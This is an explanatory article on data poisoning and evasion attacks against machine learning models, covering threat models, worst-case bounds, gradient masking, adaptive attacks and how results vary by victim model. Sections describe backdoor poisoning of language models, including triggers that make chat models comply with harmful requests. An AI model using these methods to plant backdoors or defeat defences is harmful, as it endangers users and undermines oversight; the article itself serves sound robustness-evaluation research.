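# Heuristic poisoning and evasion attacks: why their results depend on the model, and what provable robustness guarantees require

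## Poisoning, evasion and what an attack result shows

A machine learning model is a function that a computer fits to examples. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs mostly match the labels in the training data, such as emails marked as spam or legitimate. The trained model then runs on new inputs. An attacker can interfere at either stage. A poisoning attack adds, removes or alters training data so that the trained model misbehaves. An evasion attack alters an input so that the trained model gives a wrong output.

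An attacker can sometimes poison a model without breaking into a system. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, describe a firm that floods an email service with spam containing a competitor's name. The spam filter, which trains on incoming mail, learns to treat the name as a sign of spam and starts sending the competitor's genuine promotions to the junk folder.

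Attackers poison data for different purposes. An *untargeted* attack is meant to make the model worse overall. If an attacker swaps the labels on enough dog and parrot pictures, a classifier trained on them will confuse dogs and parrots generally. A *targeted* attack is meant to cause one particular mistake, such as labelling one chosen photograph of a dog as a parrot, while accuracy on everything else stays high so that nobody notices. In a *backdoor* attack, the attacker plants a trigger. For example, some training pictures of stop signs carry a yellow sticker and the label "speed limit". The trained model then labels ordinary stop signs correctly but gets them wrong whenever someone adds the sticker. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training data and test inputs.

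Evasion attacks can also use stickers, so they are easy to confuse with poisoning. A printed sticker can make a classifier mistake a stop sign for something else even if its training data were clean, because the attacker has searched for a pattern that fools the finished model. Laboratory attacks usually change the predicted label by shifting each pixel of a photograph by an amount too small for a person to see.

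### Threat models, budgets and the usual measures

An attack result means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The attacker's knowledge can range from white-box access, which means knowing everything about the system, including its architecture and training data, to black-box access, which means knowing little or nothing and typically only being able to submit inputs and see the outputs. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical, and says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test systems against worst-case adversaries. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) assumes an attacker with full knowledge, following the old security principle that a defence should not rely on secrecy.

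The corruption budget limits how much the attacker may change. For poisoning, it is usually a number or fraction of training examples. Steinhardt and colleagues start from $n$ clean examples and let the attacker add $\epsilon n$ more. For evasion, it is the maximum change to an input. A common choice lets every pixel change by at most $\epsilon$ (a bound on the $\ell_\infty$ norm), for instance by 8 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

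Results then mostly come as one of two numbers. One is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack reaches its stated goal. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) is about prompts that get a chatbot to comply with harmful requests. It treats the rate as an estimate of a probability that exists only relative to a threat model with its own goals, conditions and criteria for success. A rate per single attempt and a rate per goal after fifty attempts estimate different probabilities, so a lower rate for one system does not by itself show that the system is safer.

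Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. Running one attack and counting the inputs that are still classified correctly measures accuracy against that attack. This is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because other attacks within the budget may succeed on inputs where this one failed.

### Worst-case damage, and why exact search is rare

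Worst-case damage is the greatest harm that any attack within the budget could do. For evasion, take a trained model $m_\theta$, an input $x$ with true label $y$, a loss $\ell$ that measures how wrong the output is, and the set $N_\epsilon(x)$ of all permitted alterations of $x$. Then

$$W_{\text{evasion}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in N_\epsilon(x)} \ell\big(m_\theta(x'),\, y\big)\Big].$$

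$W_{\text{evasion}}$ is the average loss over inputs when each input is given its most harmful permitted alteration. If $\ell$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, $W_{\text{evasion}}$ is the error rate under the best possible attack, and robust accuracy is one minus that rate.

For poisoning the maximum runs over data sets. Write $D_c$ for the clean data, $D_p$ for the attacker's additions, $\hat\theta(\cdot)$ for the parameters that the learning algorithm produces from a data set, and $L$ for the loss on fresh test data:

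$$W_{\text{poisoning}} = \max_{|D_p| \le \epsilon n} L\big(\hat\theta(D_c \cup D_p)\big).$$

The target here is a learning algorithm together with its clean data, since no trained model exists until the attacker has already moved. (If the attacker may also delete or edit examples, the maximum runs over those changes as well.)

Neither formula includes the attacker's knowledge. A black-box attacker and a white-box attacker with the same budget are allowed to make the same changes, so the maximum is the same for both, although the black-box attacker has poorer means of finding it.

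Finding the most damaging change to an input within the attack budget is hard. A picture from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. Even if each pixel could only go fully up or fully down within the budget, there would be $2^{784}$ candidates, roughly $10^{236}$. The structure of a network makes it unnecessary to try them one by one, but the search can still be hard. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass a positive value on unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If we fix which units are on and which are off, the whole network is linear and the search is easy, but $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ on-off patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows manageably with the size of the network.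 Their solver discards many of the patterns early, and they used it on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake went further in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), handling image classifiers with more than 100,000 units, largely because they could prove that most units never switch within the budget. That depends on the networks they chose and on small budgets, and the worst-case running time is still exponential.

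All of these results concern networks that are already trained. In poisoning, testing each candidate attack requires a training run, and there are no fewer candidates to test. An attacker who can flip 100 labels in a two-class data set of 10,000 examples has more than $10^{241}$ ways to do it.

Most published attacks are heuristic: they search for damaging changes but don't prove that they have found the most damaging ones. Projected gradient descent, a standard evasion attack, starts at a random point near the image. At each step, it changes the pixels in the direction that raises the model's loss fastest, then moves any pixel that has left the permitted range back to the edge of that range. It stops after a set number of steps, without checking whether changes it never tried would do more damage. *Feature collision*, a poisoning method that Cinà and colleagues also call heuristic, disguises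 a training image so that the network's internal representation of it matches that of the victim's photograph. Real attackers can use even simpler methods. According to NIST, a manual analysis of 100 images that had evaded a commercial phishing detector found cropping, masking and blurring, but no optimisation.

### Bounds from below and from above

An attack that works is a proof of something. It exhibits one permitted change and the harm that followed, and the maximum over all permitted changes cannot be smaller than that. Every successful attack therefore gives a lower bound on worst-case damage, however clumsy the search behind it. A certificate, which is a proof that no attack within the budget changes a stated outcome by more than a stated amount, gives an upper bound:

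$$\text{damage from any one attack} \;\le\; W \;\le\; \text{certified limit}.$$

(For robust accuracy the directions swap: attacks bound it from above and certificates from below.)

A successful attack is enough to show that a classifier is vulnerable, but showing that it resists attack requires an upper bound on the error any attack could cause. Steinhardt and colleagues raised the test error of a film review classifier from 12% to 23% by adding 3% poisoned data, which shows that it is vulnerable even if the true maximum error is unknown. They also tested a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, with a defence that discards outlying training points. None of their attacks pushed its error above 4%, even with 30% poisoned data. That alone would be weak evidence of robustness, because the space of possible attacks is close to limitless, but they also computed an upper bound of 7%. The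 bound is approximate, since it assumes that the data set is large and that removing outliers barely affects the clean data. The defence is also idealised, since it knows the true centre of each class. Under these assumptions, no attack could push the error above 7%.

The bounds on robust accuracy are occasionally equal. For one MNIST classifier and a budget of 0.1 on a 0-to-1 brightness scale, Tjeng and colleagues found a successful alteration for 4.38% of test images and certified all the remaining images. The classifier's robust accuracy on that test set is therefore 95.62%, and no future attack within the same budget can lower it.

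### One measurement, two unknowns

Usually there is a gap, and only the lower end of it is on record. Call the difference between worst-case damage and what a particular attack achieved the *attack shortfall*. Then, by definition,

$$\text{measured damage} = \text{worst-case damage} - \text{attack shortfall}.$$

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, introduced this quantity for evasion, calling it a model's "obscurity" to an attacker. They stress that the average loss on held-out data is an unbiased estimate of the true expected loss, whereas damage under a heuristic attack is biased downwards as an estimate of worst-case damage. More test data makes both estimates more precise but does not remove the bias in the second.

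The identity is trivial as algebra, but it has an awkward consequence for anyone who compares models. Let one attack do damage $D_A$ to model A and $D_B$ to model B, with worst cases $W_A$, $W_B$ and shortfalls $S_A$, $S_B$. Then

$$D_A - D_B = (W_A - W_B) - (S_A - S_B).$$

Suppose an attack lowers model A's accuracy by 60 points and model B's by only 20. Several situations could produce this result. The worst-case drops might be 65 and 25, in which case the search came within 5 points of both and B is much more robust. Both might be 65, in which case the search worked well on A but got stuck on B and missed 45 points. B's worst-case drop could even be 80, which would make B less robust than A.

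An attack result can therefore be "model-dependent" in two senses. The worst-case damage may differ between models, which is a property of the models and matters to anyone choosing between them. Or the attack shortfall may differ, which depends on how well a particular search works on a particular model, and a better search could remove that difference. The attack result combines the two effects and doesn't show how much each contributes. Running the same attack on more test inputs doesn't help, because both remain unknown.

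Evidence from outside the original experiment does help, and the easiest option is a stronger attack. PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up an image before classifying it, kept 75% accuracy against the strongest attack from its original evaluation when Uesato and colleagues reproduced it on small colour photographs. They then attacked the whole pipeline with a search that needs no gradients, and accuracy fell to about 10%. At least 65 points of the apparent robustness had therefore come from the weakness of the original attack. In the same study, a network that had undergone adversarial training (training on attacked inputs with their correct labels) had a lower accuracy of 47% against a gradient attack, but the gradient-free search succeeded where the gradient attack had failed on only 0.2% of images.

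A stronger attack that succeeds proves that the earlier shortfall was large, but if it fails, the shortfall may be small or both searches may have missed the same successful attacks. Uesato and colleagues call their evidence on adversarial training "far from conclusive".

Exact search removes that doubt where it is feasible. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) searched for the smallest pixel change that produces a chosen wrong label in a small MNIST network and in an adversarially trained copy of it. A heuristic attack can match this minimum or overestimate it, but never underestimate it. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that attacks sometimes overestimate it drastically. On the 35 cases that the exact solver finished for both networks, the attack found changes averaging 0.042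 on the ordinary network and 0.18 on the adversarially trained one, while the true minima averaged 0.039 and 0.165. The attack came within about 12% of the minimum on both, so nearly all of the difference between the networks was real, and adversarial training had made the necessary change about four times larger.

Individual cases varied more than the averages suggest. In many, the smallest change that fooled the network was 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack found, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. In 7 of the 35 cases, the hardened network was easier to fool than the original. The experiment was also very small. The network had fewer than a hundred hidden units, and even so the solver finished only 38 of its 90 searches on the original version.

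## Why poisoning results depend on the victim model

Carlini and colleagues could compare an attack with the true minimum because their networks were already trained. A poisoning attacker has to prepare the data before the victim (whoever trains on it) chooses an architecture and a training recipe. Many attackers therefore design the poison around a guess about those choices, and if the guess is wrong, an attack that would have worked on another model can fail.

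### Two nested problems

In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the trained model to give one chosen image $x_t$ a wrong label $y_{\text{adv}}$. Write $D_p$ for the poisoned examples and $D$ for the whole training set with those examples in it. The attacker's problem is

$$\min_{D_p}\; \ell\big(m_{\hat\theta}(x_t),\, y_{\text{adv}}\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \hat\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \ell\big(m_\theta(x),\, y\big).$$

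The right-hand part is the victim's training, which looks for the weights $\hat\theta$ that best fit the data. The left-hand part is the attacker's choice of data, scored by how readily a model with those weights gives $x_t$ the wrong label. Because one minimisation is nested inside the other, this is called a *bi-level* optimisation. In most of the image studies below, the attacker may only alter some training images slightly and must leave their correct labels unchanged. This is *clean-label* poisoning, which is meant to escape notice by a person checking the data.

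Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that the attacker's objective depends on $D_p$ only through the finished weights. Testing each candidate set of poisons therefore requires a training run, and a single from-scratch run in their experiments took up to an hour and 40 minutes even though the photographs were tiny. Improving a candidate is harder still, because the attacker would need to know how the final weights would shift if one pixel in one training image changed. For many linear classifiers, the attacker can calculate this shift with calculus, because training has a single best solution that moves smoothly with the data. A deep network has no single solution, since its weights result from tens of thousands of small updates, each of which depends on the one before, and different random starting weights lead to different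 networks even when the data are identical. Xu and colleagues therefore train eight networks per attack and count how many make the intended mistake.

### What the attacks solve instead

Published attacks replace the inner problem with a condition that the attacker can check on their own network. An image classifier can be divided into two parts. A *feature extractor*, which makes up nearly all of the network, turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a final linear layer turns the features into a label. In *transfer learning*, the victim takes a ready-made extractor and often freezes it, training only the final layer on new data.

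Feature collision, the disguise mentioned in the previous section, relies only on matching features. If an altered image of a frog has nearly the same features as the target, a photograph of an aeroplane, then a final layer that learns to classify the altered image as a frog will very probably classify the target as a frog too. The attacker doesn't have to simulate training, but this reasoning only holds if the victim uses the attacker's feature extractor and leaves it more or less unchanged. A different extractor may give the two images very different features.

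*Convex polytope* loosens the condition by using several poisoned images $x_1, \dots, x_J$ at once. Their features only have to surround those of the target, so that

$$f(x_t) = \sum_j c_j f(x_j), \qquad c_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j c_j = 1,$$

where $f$ is the extractor. A linear layer compares "frog" with any other class through a score $s(x) = w \cdot f(x) + b$, and it follows that $s(x_t) = \sum_j c_j\, s(x_j)$. If the trained layer labels every poisoned image a frog, all the scores on the right are positive, so the target's score is positive as well. That conclusion is exact. It still requires the victim to have the extractor $f$, and the final layer to have fitted all the poisoned images.

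Gradient matching is meant for victims who train the whole network from scratch, so the attacker can't rely on a fixed feature extractor. Each training step moves the weights in the direction that most reduces the loss on the current examples. The attacker alters the poisoned images until they move the weights in the same direction as the target would if it carried the wrong label the attacker wants. If the two directions agreed throughout training, learning from the innocent-looking images would also teach the model to give the target that label.

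But the attacker computes these gradients on their own network. The victim's weights will follow a different path during training, and the poison itself changes that path. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, note that nothing guarantees the gradients will keep matching. They also object that the original attack matches only the gradient's direction and ignores its size. A network already fits correctly labelled images well, so poisoned images with correct labels produce small gradients, which those from the clean data may outweigh.

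All of these shortcuts add to the attack shortfall described in the previous section. If the victim's extractor or gradients differ from the attacker's, the poisons do less damage, even though a different set of poisons might have worked on that victim.

### What happened when the victim changed

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues retested four attacks from the previous few years on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes. Two of the attacks, feature collision and convex polytope, target a single image. The other two, the clean-label backdoor and the hidden-trigger backdoor (a backdoor version of feature collision), target any image that carries a small trigger patch.

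The researchers first reproduced each attack in roughly its original set-up, then changed one component at a time. They ran 100 trials per setting, each with a randomly drawn target and one of ten trained copies of the network. The standard error is therefore at most five percentage points, so the larger differences below are not noise. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Original set-up | With augmentation and SGD | ResNet-18 as victim | Architecture unknown to the attacker |
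|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92 | 51 | 4 | 4 |
| Convex polytope | 88 | 19 | 88 | 16 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86 | 1 | 80 | 86 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69 | 11 | 18 | 2 |

(Two entries merely repeat the original result. Convex polytope's inventors had already used ResNet-18, and the clean-label backdoor had already faced an architecture other than the one behind its poisons.)

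Data augmentation means that the victim randomly flips and crops the training images, which nearly everyone who trains image classifiers does. Every attack lost at least 40 points when augmentation came in together with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual optimiser for such networks. Schwarzschild and colleagues also conclude that training with SGD makes a network much harder to poison than training with Adam, the optimiser in the original tests of feature collision and convex polytope. Their own appendix supports this for only one of the two. With augmentation on in both cases, convex polytope succeeded 37% of the time against Adam and 12% against SGD, but feature collision managed 42% against Adam and 51% against SGD. (The appendix's 12% also doesn't agree with the 19% in the main text, which the table above uses. The drop from 88% is enormous either way.)

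Architecture mattered just as much. Feature collision originally targeted a variant of AlexNet, an early design that few people would now deploy. That variant labelled only 74% of clean test images correctly. Against ResNet-18, a later and far more common design, feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 4%, and the hidden-trigger backdoor's fell from 69% to 18%.

More realistic tests didn't always make attacks less successful. In the original transfer-learning tests, the victim's extractor had already trained on the photographs that the attacker then poisoned. Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the tests with ResNet-18 extractors trained on a separate collection, CIFAR-100, and gave the attacker the same extractor as the victim. Feature collision succeeded in 16% of trials, but convex polytope rose from 88% to 100%. Both attacks depend on knowing the extractor, but feature collision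 usually failed even with that knowledge.

### A robust victim or a wrong guess?

Attack success also fell steeply in a standardised benchmark that the same researchers built. The victim trained a final layer on 2,500 photographs, 25 of them poisoned, and the attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness steps. Bullseye Polytope, a later refinement of convex polytope, succeeded in 85% of trials when the victim used the same ResNet-18 extractor as the attacker. Its success rate averaged 8.5% when the victim used one of two other designs, VGG11 or MobileNetV2.

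A second benchmark, on the TinyImageNet image collection, makes it unlikely that VGG networks are simply harder to poison, though it doesn't settle the question for MobileNetV2. The attacker prepared for a VGG16 and succeeded every time against it, but averaged only 10.5% against the unfamiliar MobileNetV2 and ResNet-34. VGG11 had been a hard victim in the first benchmark, where the attacker prepared for a ResNet. The two benchmarks use different images and network sizes, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it points to the attacker's knowledge of the victim, rather than the victim's architecture, as the explanation.

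Using more poisoned images and preparing them on several architectures also recovered much of the success lost against unknown extractors. With 250 poisoned images, feature collision succeeded in 93% of trials against the known extractor and 17% against the unknown ones. When the attacker prepared the poison on several architectures, it succeeded in 79% of trials against the known extractor and 69% against the unknown ones. It is unclear from the description whether those architectures included the victims' own. If they did, this was no longer a true black-box test.

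Chen and colleagues supply a cleaner comparison, because their attacker knew the architecture in every case. Their target was a physical car instead of a single photograph. The attacker had ten pictures of it and succeeded if the poisoned network mislabelled others taken from different angles. With the original form of gradient matching, the success rate was 82% against ResNet-18 and 30% against a small convolutional network called ConvNet64. Anyone choosing between the two on that evidence would pick ConvNet64. But when the researchers matched the gradients by their ordinary (Euclidean) distance, which takes size into account as well as direction, the rates were 87% and 75%. A gap of 52 points had shrunk to 12 without any change to the victims. Most of what looked like robustness in ConvNet64 was a weakness of the attack. (Distance matching isn't a stronger attack across the board. On a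 100-class subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, it did much worse than the original, at 17% against 48%.)

In the same study, the original attack succeeded 39% of the time when neither side used augmentation, and 82% of the time when the victim used it and the attacker had allowed for it. Its lowest success rate was 12%, when the attacker had allowed for augmentation but the victim didn't use any. Augmentation therefore gave no protection of its own in this set-up. The low rates in the 2021 tests may partly reflect attackers who had prepared for a training recipe that the victim didn't follow.

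### The same attack at 26% and at 79%

In the 2021 CIFAR-10 benchmark, gradient matching had an average success rate of 26% against models trained from scratch, and none of the other five attacks exceeded 3%. Xu and colleagues, who took their attacks from that benchmark, report an average of 78.94% for gradient matching, also on CIFAR-10 and with the same share of poisoned data.

| | Schwarzschild and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
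|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 26% | 78.94% |
| Poisoned share of training data | 1% | 1% |
| Victim architectures | ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and VGG11 | ResNet-18 |
| Attacker's knowledge | one trained ResNet-18 | clean data, architecture and training recipe |
| Passes through the training data | 200 | 40 |
| Targets | random images, each with a random wrong class | the first 100 test images of planes, each with all nine wrong classes |
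| Trials | 100 per architecture | 8 per combination of image and wrong class |
| Largest change to a pixel | 8 of 255 steps | not stated |

Part of the gap between 26% and 79% comes from averaging across victim models. The 26% is the mean of 45% on ResNet-18, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11, and the attacker had prepared the poison on a ResNet-18. On ResNet-18 alone, the comparison is 45% against 79%.

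Neither paper establishes what accounts for the other 34 points. The limit on pixel changes is an obvious possible explanation. Chen and colleagues found that their own attack's success depended more on this limit than on the number of poisoned images, and feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 7% when Schwarzschild and colleagues set the limit at 8 steps. But Xu and colleagues don't state their limit, so readers can't tell whether it differed. Chen and colleagues' results contain a similar gap. They list 45% for the original attack on ResNet-18 in the 2021 benchmark, where the limit was 8 steps, and report 82% in their car experiment, where it was 16. The targets also differed between those two tests, so comparing them doesn't show how much the limit mattered.

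The choice of targets could matter a great deal, because success rates vary widely from one image to the next. But planes don't seem to be easy targets, since they were among the harder images to poison in a separate experiment by Xu and colleagues that covered all ten classes. The remaining difference is the length of training, 40 passes against 200, and neither study varied it while holding the rest fixed. The two reported success rates for gradient matching against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data poisoned are 45% and 79%, and the difference between them has no established explanation.

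### Poisons that carry over

Some poisons work on models that the attacker didn't prepare for. In Chen and colleagues' car experiment, poison prepared on a VGG11 with the original gradient matching succeeded 61% of the time against ResNet-18, 41% against MobileNetV2 and 51% against LeViT-384, which has attention layers and is built quite differently from VGG11. These rates are far above the single-digit black-box results of 2021, but the attacker had twice the pixel limit, and the researchers had picked VGG11 because its poisons transferred best.

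Simple backdoors transfer between models even more easily. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, stamped a white square on some training images, gave those images a false label, and trained a logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest. On handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, with 5% to 20% of the data poisoned, the backdoor worked on between 96.67% and 100% of test images for all three models. The attacker didn't need to guess which model the victim would use, because the false label ties the square directly to the wrong class, and any model that can learn a strong pattern will learn that association. Clean-label poison instead creates the association through one network's features or gradients, so another network may not learn it.

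The same two researchers also flipped labels at random, and here the models did differ. With 20% of the digit labels wrong, logistic regression lost 7 points of accuracy, the support vector machine lost 5 and the random forest lost less than 1. This is weak evidence about the worst-case damage to a random forest, because nobody searched for the flips that would lower its accuracy most. The study is also small, with 8,000 training images per collection and one random seed.

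Language models provide evidence on a larger scale, although mostly across sizes of one design. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) used gradient matching to make a model complete a secret prompt with a secret token, although the two never appeared together in the training text. They prepared poisons on models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters and tested them on all three sizes. The smallest model was most vulnerable to poisons prepared on the largest model and least vulnerable to those prepared on a model of its own size.

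The researchers report this as p-values, the probability that an unpoisoned model would match the secrets equally well by luck. These range from about $8 \times 10^{-4}$ for poisons from the smallest model to $3 \times 10^{-11}$ for poisons from the largest. The test used four secrets and counted a hit when the right token was among the model's ten most likely, from a vocabulary of 49,136. The probability of a chance hit is therefore about 1 in 5,000, and the reported p-values correspond to one, two and three hits out of four. These results are good evidence that poisons transfer between model sizes, but so few hits are thin evidence that larger models make better poisons. All the models also shared a tokenizer (the component that splits text into units), and the researchers warn that transfer to another tokenizer isn't guaranteed.

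### A near-constant number of documents

The best-known result on model size comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, they trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents were designed to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 poisoned documents the backdoor worked at every size, but with 100 the researchers did not see it succeed.

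The percentage of poisoned data hardly mattered in this experiment, although earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage, which would make large models very hard to poison. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. If the researchers had poisoned 0.00016% of the text for both models, the small one would have received only about a dozen poisoned documents. It would probably have looked robust and the large one vulnerable, only because the researchers had set the budget as a percentage instead of a number of documents.

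The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage of the training data in two further experiments. One continued training Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a trigger that switched its output from English to German. The other fine-tuned finished chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them.

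The finding is strong evidence that this kind of attack doesn't weaken as models grow, at least up to 13 billion parameters, but it covers only the attacks that were tested. Because 250 documents were enough, an attacker needs at most 250 at each of those sizes. The failures with 100 don't rule out success with 100. A better attack might need fewer documents, and the reduction might differ between model sizes. The models trained from scratch were also all dense transformers, the standard design for language models, so two of them may resemble each other far more than a VGG11 resembles a ResNet-18.

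Training after the poisoning also affects the result. In the Pythia experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. The speed depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the data, even though every mixture had worked almost perfectly at first.

Later training can make the effect of poisoning depend on model size, even if it did not before. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports on models trained on public discussions containing planted comments that favoured one name over another. Before any fine-tuning, the comments shifted the models' preferences by roughly the same amount at every size. After identical instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the shift, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

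Instruction tuning can strengthen a poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tracks a backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter model whose training text was 0.1% poison, and counts a success if any of 32 attempts triggers the behaviour. The success rate was 0.2% after pretraining, 22.5% after instruction tuning, and still 20% after two more stages of training. These figures come from a single training run, but testing that model only after pretraining would have suggested that the poison had failed.

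## Why evasion results depend on attack code and on the defence

An evasion attacker works on a finished model and has no training run to guess at. Even so, two attacks on the same model can give very different pictures of it. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed attacks on image classifiers and found two whose inventors had used the same CIFAR-10 network, which had undergone a form of adversarial training. Without any attack, it mislabels 15% of test images. An attack named SSAH raised that to 21%, and one named A³ raised it to 47%, although both attackers had the network's full parameters. SSAH had fooled an undefended classifier on 99.96% of images, so its record there was no guide to its strength against a hardened one. (The review doesn't give the pixel limits for this pair, and unequal limits could explain part of the gap.)

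### The search and its settings

Gradient-based attacks come in two forms. A *fixed-budget* attack, such as projected gradient descent, searches for the change within a set size limit that raises the loss most. A *minimum-norm* attack searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. Both must keep every pixel value between black and white. The size of a change can be measured as the largest shift in any pixel value ($\ell_\infty$), the Euclidean length of the change ($\ell_2$), the sum of all the shifts ($\ell_1$) or the number of values that change ($\ell_0$).

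Both kinds of attack follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the pixels raises the loss fastest. Their results therefore depend on settings unrelated to the model's robustness, including the choice of loss. Many attacks try to raise the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. Suppose a classifier gives three classes the scores 4, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. Multiplying all the model's scores by 100 changes no prediction on any input, so robust accuracy stays the same, but the probability of the second class falls from about 5% to about $10^{-130}$. The gradient shrinks with the probabilities of the wrong classes, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds a number that small to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow and stays at its starting point.

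A different loss avoids this. The attack APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that sets its own step size, can instead push down the ratio

$$\frac{s_y - \max_{j \ne y} s_j}{s_{(1)} - s_{(3)}},$$

where $s_y$ is the score of the correct class and $s_{(1)}$ and $s_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example it is 3/4 before the multiplication and 300/400 after it, so the search runs exactly as before.

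Results also depend on the attack's step size. If the limit is 8 brightness levels and the attack takes 40 steps of 0.1 levels each, it can only get halfway to the limit. If the steps are too large, it can jump back and forth across a small damaging region without landing in it. Many attacks therefore start with large steps and shrink them, as APGD does when the loss stops rising.

A search can also get stuck at a point where every small change makes the attack less effective. Restarting from several random points and keeping the best result helps, but takes more computation. This is usually measured in forward passes, which compute the model's output, and backward passes, which compute the gradient. Attacks use different numbers of passes per step, so two attacks run for the same number of steps can use different amounts of computation.

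Some attack implementations return the last image they reached instead of the best one. If a search finds a successful image at step 60 but ends on an unsuccessful one at step 100, it counts as a failure.

### When gradients mislead

In *gradient masking*, a defence makes gradients uninformative while damaging inputs still exist within the budget. Multiplying the scores by 100 is the simplest case. Rounding pixel values to a few brightness levels has a similar effect, because the output stays constant until a pixel crosses a rounding threshold and then jumps. Between jumps, the gradient is zero and doesn't show where the next jump is. Random changes to the input or the network make the gradient noisy, so the attack's successive steps partly cancel out.

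Defences can mask gradients without their designers intending it. When a designer trains or selects a defence for its accuracy against one gradient attack, the defence can score well because the model is robust or because the attack's search fails, and the score does not distinguish between the two. PixelDefend is an example of a defence that made the search fail, since its accuracy collapsed under a search that did not use gradients.

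In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference. Each had been claimed, without proof, to withstand white-box attacks. They found that seven relied on masked gradients, and they broke six of those completely and one partially within the threat models set in the original papers. They used a smooth approximation to compute gradients through steps that had no useful gradient, and averaged over many random draws when a defence was random.

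These are *adaptive* attacks, meaning that the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to get around it. (This is unrelated to APGD's adaptive step size.) A year later, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) still wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that "most papers that propose defenses are quickly shown to be incorrect", and gave the difficulty of evaluation as a large part of the reason. By then many designers were testing their defences with adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose designers had tried to do so.

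Adaptive attacks take expert work, and attacks built for different defences are hard to compare. Croce and Hein (2020) offered a standard alternative, AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail. Two are versions of APGD, one is the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), and the fourth needs no gradients, so a defence cannot stop it by masking them. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported in all cases but one, often by more than ten percentage points. However, a defence with an unusual structure can withstand all four attacks and fail against one designed for it.

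Language model defences have repeated much of this history. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted attacks to each of twelve published defences. They reported attack success rates above 90% against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most had found rates near zero.

### Testing the attack

Evaluators can test an attack before they treat its failure as evidence that a defence is robust. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes modifying the defended network slightly so that every test image is certain to have a damaging alteration within the budget, which a competent attack should find. For eleven of thirteen published defences, the attack used in the original evaluation failed this test, while stronger attacks that had since broken the defences passed.

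An attack that fails the test will very likely overestimate robustness, but passing does not rule this out, because damaging inputs may be harder to find in the unaltered network. The published version is mainly for networks that end in a linear layer, and other designs need their own test.

### One hundred and two implementations

An attack's results depend on its code as well as its method. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) collected 20 gradient-based attacks in 102 implementations, some written by the attacks' inventors and the rest taken from six public libraries. They ran these in more than 800 configurations, on the whole CIFAR-10 test set and on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They used five CIFAR-10 classifiers and four ImageNet classifiers, with one undefended classifier in each group.

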